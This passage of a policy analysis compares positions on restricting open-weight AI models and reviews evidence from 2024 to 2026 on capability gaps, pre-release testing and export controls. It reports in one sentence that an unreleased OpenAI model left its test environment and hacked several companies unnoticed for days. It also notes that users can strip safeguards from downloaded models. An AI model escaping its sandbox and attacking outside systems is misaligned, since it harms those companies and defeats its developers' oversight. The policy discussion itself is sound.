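FLI's row in this table is based on its June 2024 Senate paper, not its comment to NTIA. OpenAI has no row because it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups.

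| | What to do now | What would trigger limits | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Require audits and licenses for the most advanced models | Passing any one threshold for computing, parameters, data or test scores | Developers: that the system is safe, secure and of net public benefit |
| Opponents of restrictions (Stanford and Princeton scholars, CDT, EleutherAI, Databricks) | Allow open weights and study marginal risk | Strong evidence of added risk, for some; Databricks would allow even frontier weights | In effect, those who want limits: that open weights add serious risk |
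| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Develop tests and prepare narrow export controls | Substantial help with making pandemic-capable pathogens, where the risks of open access exceed the benefits | Mainly the government: that a model has such abilities |
| CAIP and MIRI | Set a rule against releasing dangerous weights; MIRI accepts openness for the models of early 2024 | High risk, for CAIP; lack of confidence that release is safe, for MIRI | For MIRI, developers: that release will not cause significant harm |
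| NTIA | Monitor, build expertise and leave weights unrestricted | Marginal risks that substantially outweigh marginal benefits | The government: that there is significant evidence of risk |

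## The main disagreements and the evidence since 2024

NTIA's choice to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them made sense only if signs of danger would appear in time and the US government could then act on them. Both assumptions look weaker than they did in July 2024. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are now only months behind the best closed ones.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

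NTIA wanted evidence of added risk before any restriction, though it conceded that this evidence might come only after release. FLI and MIRI put the burden of proof on developers. The best reason for this is that a developer who wrongly withholds weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published.

The argument is weaker if someone else is about to publish an equally capable model, because withholding then helps only until that happens. Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed an open letter in favor of open weights that Microsoft led in July 2026. The signatories, who included NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI, argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In one example from the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model left its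 test environment and hacked into several companies, and OpenAI did not notice for days, according to FLI's newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

NTIA found in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than the internet did. Within a year, leading developers were no longer sure that this was true of their own closed models. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic (2025) announced extra safeguards against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) reported a similar precaution over biology in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Neither company had shown that a beginner could make a weapon with its model's help. Their doubts would not have justified a restriction on weights under NTIA's standard, but would have been reason enough under FLI's to keep the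 weights private.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger one as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a skilled attacker might be able to do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The modified model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models.

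So a developer can get useful evidence before release, and NTIA's timing problem depends partly on who runs the tests and when. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and other people may later find better ways to improve the model. The comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass each time someone releases a stronger one.

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing results on its hacking ability or its safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within NIST, published some of the missing information in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is weak evidence about whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

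According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the tasks, but its ability matters more because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, which came out five months after OpenAI began taking precautions against biological misuse. If GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as it is overall, anyone can now download the kind of model that developers of closed models think needs strong safeguards. But this is an inference from general scores, and it is far from proof that an open model has given an attacker real help.

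Anthropic, which sells closed models, said in response to the July letter that it did not want a ban on open weights as a category. It worried that biology might favor attackers, because a capable model could speed up work on a pandemic virus while the defense would take years. It wanted "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle such questions. NTIA proposed something similar in 2024 but did not specify which models should be tested.

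The evidence on hacking is more concrete. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. In 2024, NTIA was unsure whether open models would add much to the free tools hackers already had.

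Some observers were less worried. A week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a Semafor columnist called it "kind of 'meh'" and much worse than the top models at finding security flaws. That criticism is fair, but a criminal may still prefer a weaker model if nobody can cut off access to it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found K3 far behind the leading US models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks.

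### How much warning monitoring gives

NTIA hoped to solve the timing problem by watching closed models. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones. Suppose testers find in January that a closed model can guide a hobbyist through making a weapon. If open models trail by 18 months, the government has until the middle of the following year to control the materials or write a narrow rule on weights, but if they trail by three months, it has only until April.

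Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, estimated six to twelve. MIRI suggested roughly two years, but based this on a single pair of models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7b, and called the estimate naive.

Later estimates of the gap are mostly shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability that October.

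| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | One open and one closed model | About 2 years |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Leading open and closed models | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | Open and closed models of similar performance | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
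| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Public tests seem to make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models for tests they can see.

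How far open models trail closed ones also depends on the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. It also found the open models cheaper to run. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

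An average gap can also hide sudden changes. The benchmark analysis found the gap at its smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap near its widest, almost ten months, only a few weeks earlier. The two use different tests, so one may be wrong about that winter. But if both are roughly right, a single release closed most of the gap. The gap could also widen suddenly. UK AISI warned that its figure did not show whether open models would soon match the big jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

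NTIA took nine months just to get from Biden's order to a report recommending a policy, which is longer than nearly all the estimates since 2025. Four to seven months may be enough to warn companies and fix software, which is how UK AISI suggests using the time, but it looks too short for agencies to gather evidence, agree on a rule and defend it in court unless they have done most of the work in advance.

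### Picking out the most capable models

Any rule for advanced models also has to define which models count as advanced. Thresholds based on size become outdated quickly. In NTIA's example, Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet the executive order's definition could have covered only Llama 2 70B.

Meta made up for Llama 3 8B's smaller size by training it on more data, about 15 trillion tokens against 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 8.4 × 10^23 for Llama 2 70B, so a threshold based on training compute would have treated them almost alike. FLI's proposed limit of more than 2 trillion tokens would have covered Llama 3 8B but narrowly excluded Llama 2 70B. Using several measures would therefore have helped here, although neither model was dangerous enough to need a license.

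The trend has continued. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has roughly tripled each year since 2022. In August 2025, it also found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The leading open models are still huge (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), so a size threshold would catch the first open model with a dangerous ability but miss the small ones that followed.

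Measuring what a model can do avoids this problem, but the regulator has to choose the tests, and that choice can change the result a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 less than 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the difference was 36 points. Results for hacking also varied by test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat the leading US models on the CyberGym benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch AI's broader index put it more than half a year behind.

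Private tests are harder to game, but a developer can't use them to check whether its model would be legal to release. They can also miss abilities that better prompting or more training would bring out. UK AISI thought its setup probably underestimated the open models' abilities slightly for this reason. The best approach is probably to use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what to do about them. Small, specialized biology models would still need a separate rule for deciding which ones to test.

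### Limits on US developers when the leaders are Chinese

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as leading open-weight models. CAISI judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. If the US had banned its own companies' open models that month, an attacker could still have downloaded a Chinese one that was probably at least as capable.

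David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, cited Kimi K3 to argue against US approval rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he thought such rules would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. This is a strong objection to a US ban on models no better than those China already publishes. It is weaker against rules for an American model that is clearly ahead, since nobody else could release an equally capable one for some months.

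The US may also have some influence over what Chinese companies can release. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that others had tried to distill its Claude models on an industrial scale, and it added technical defenses. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, better defenses could delay their release of more capable models. However, the companies behind the July letter, published by Microsoft (2026), opposed broad restrictions on such techniques and asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying.

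China might also stop publishing its best models. In a speech the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems (*Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, The Wire China, 2026). Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, much like the staged releases some commenters had recommended to NTIA. By October, Epoch AI was treating GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

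In October 2026 China's government drafted export controls on AI technology, with an exemption for technology that is already public. The controls would not affect models people can already download, but they could let Beijing influence whether new models are released, because those are not public before release. If Beijing restricted the strongest models, US limits would matter more than they do now.

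### US policy after NTIA's report

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after NTIA's report. In July, the White House (2025) published *America's AI Action Plan*, which left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA's new task was to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

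NTIA does not seem to have built the monitoring program it had recommended, but CAISI has done part of the work. CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and in 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and estimated how far the model trailed US ones, as NTIA had wanted. However, it finished the GLM-5.2 tests three weeks after the weights became available to download. Testing was quicker for Kimi K3, which Moonshot offered as a service on 16 July, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates, but neither government could have stopped the release. The testing is also still not linked to government action, since CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not set a level of ability at which the government would respond.

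The first advanced models the government restricted were closed ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result licensing in practice.

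Open models got lighter treatment. Trump had signed another order on 2 June that led to a voluntary review of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by US companies and added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the US government also considered banning open models that summer and decided against it. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies.

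The exemption makes some sense while open models are weaker. But it means the government reviews only the models whose developers can still respond to a problem. By the 2026 estimates, an exempt model may be only months behind the models under review.

### FLI's later position

FLI's latest detailed position on open weights appears to date from March 2025, when it advised the White House on the AI plan released that July. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) wrote for FLI that the US should put export controls on a small category of the riskiest models, with no exception for open source. An expert body such as NIST would decide which models to include, taking account of their potential for catastrophic cyberattacks, their usefulness to terrorists and the views of intelligence agencies.

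This proposal is narrower than the licensing system FLI proposed to the Senate in 2024, and closer to the Johns Hopkins plan for controls on specific dangerous abilities. It would still amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the models it covers, because anything posted publicly online also reaches foreign users. The White House did not adopt it.

In 2026 FLI concentrated on other dangers. Its July newsletter called for a verifiable pause in AI development. On 28 September its policy director, Mark Brakel, urged governments to press companies to limit the use of AI to improve itself (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A pause that included China would affect both open and closed developers.

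Van Beek also proposed controls on the chips that run the riskiest models. The chips would need a regularly renewed license and would shut down outside approved places. This is the part of FLI's plan that could in principle restrict the use of a model after someone has copied its weights, but it would not affect chips made without the controls or models small enough to run on ordinary hardware.
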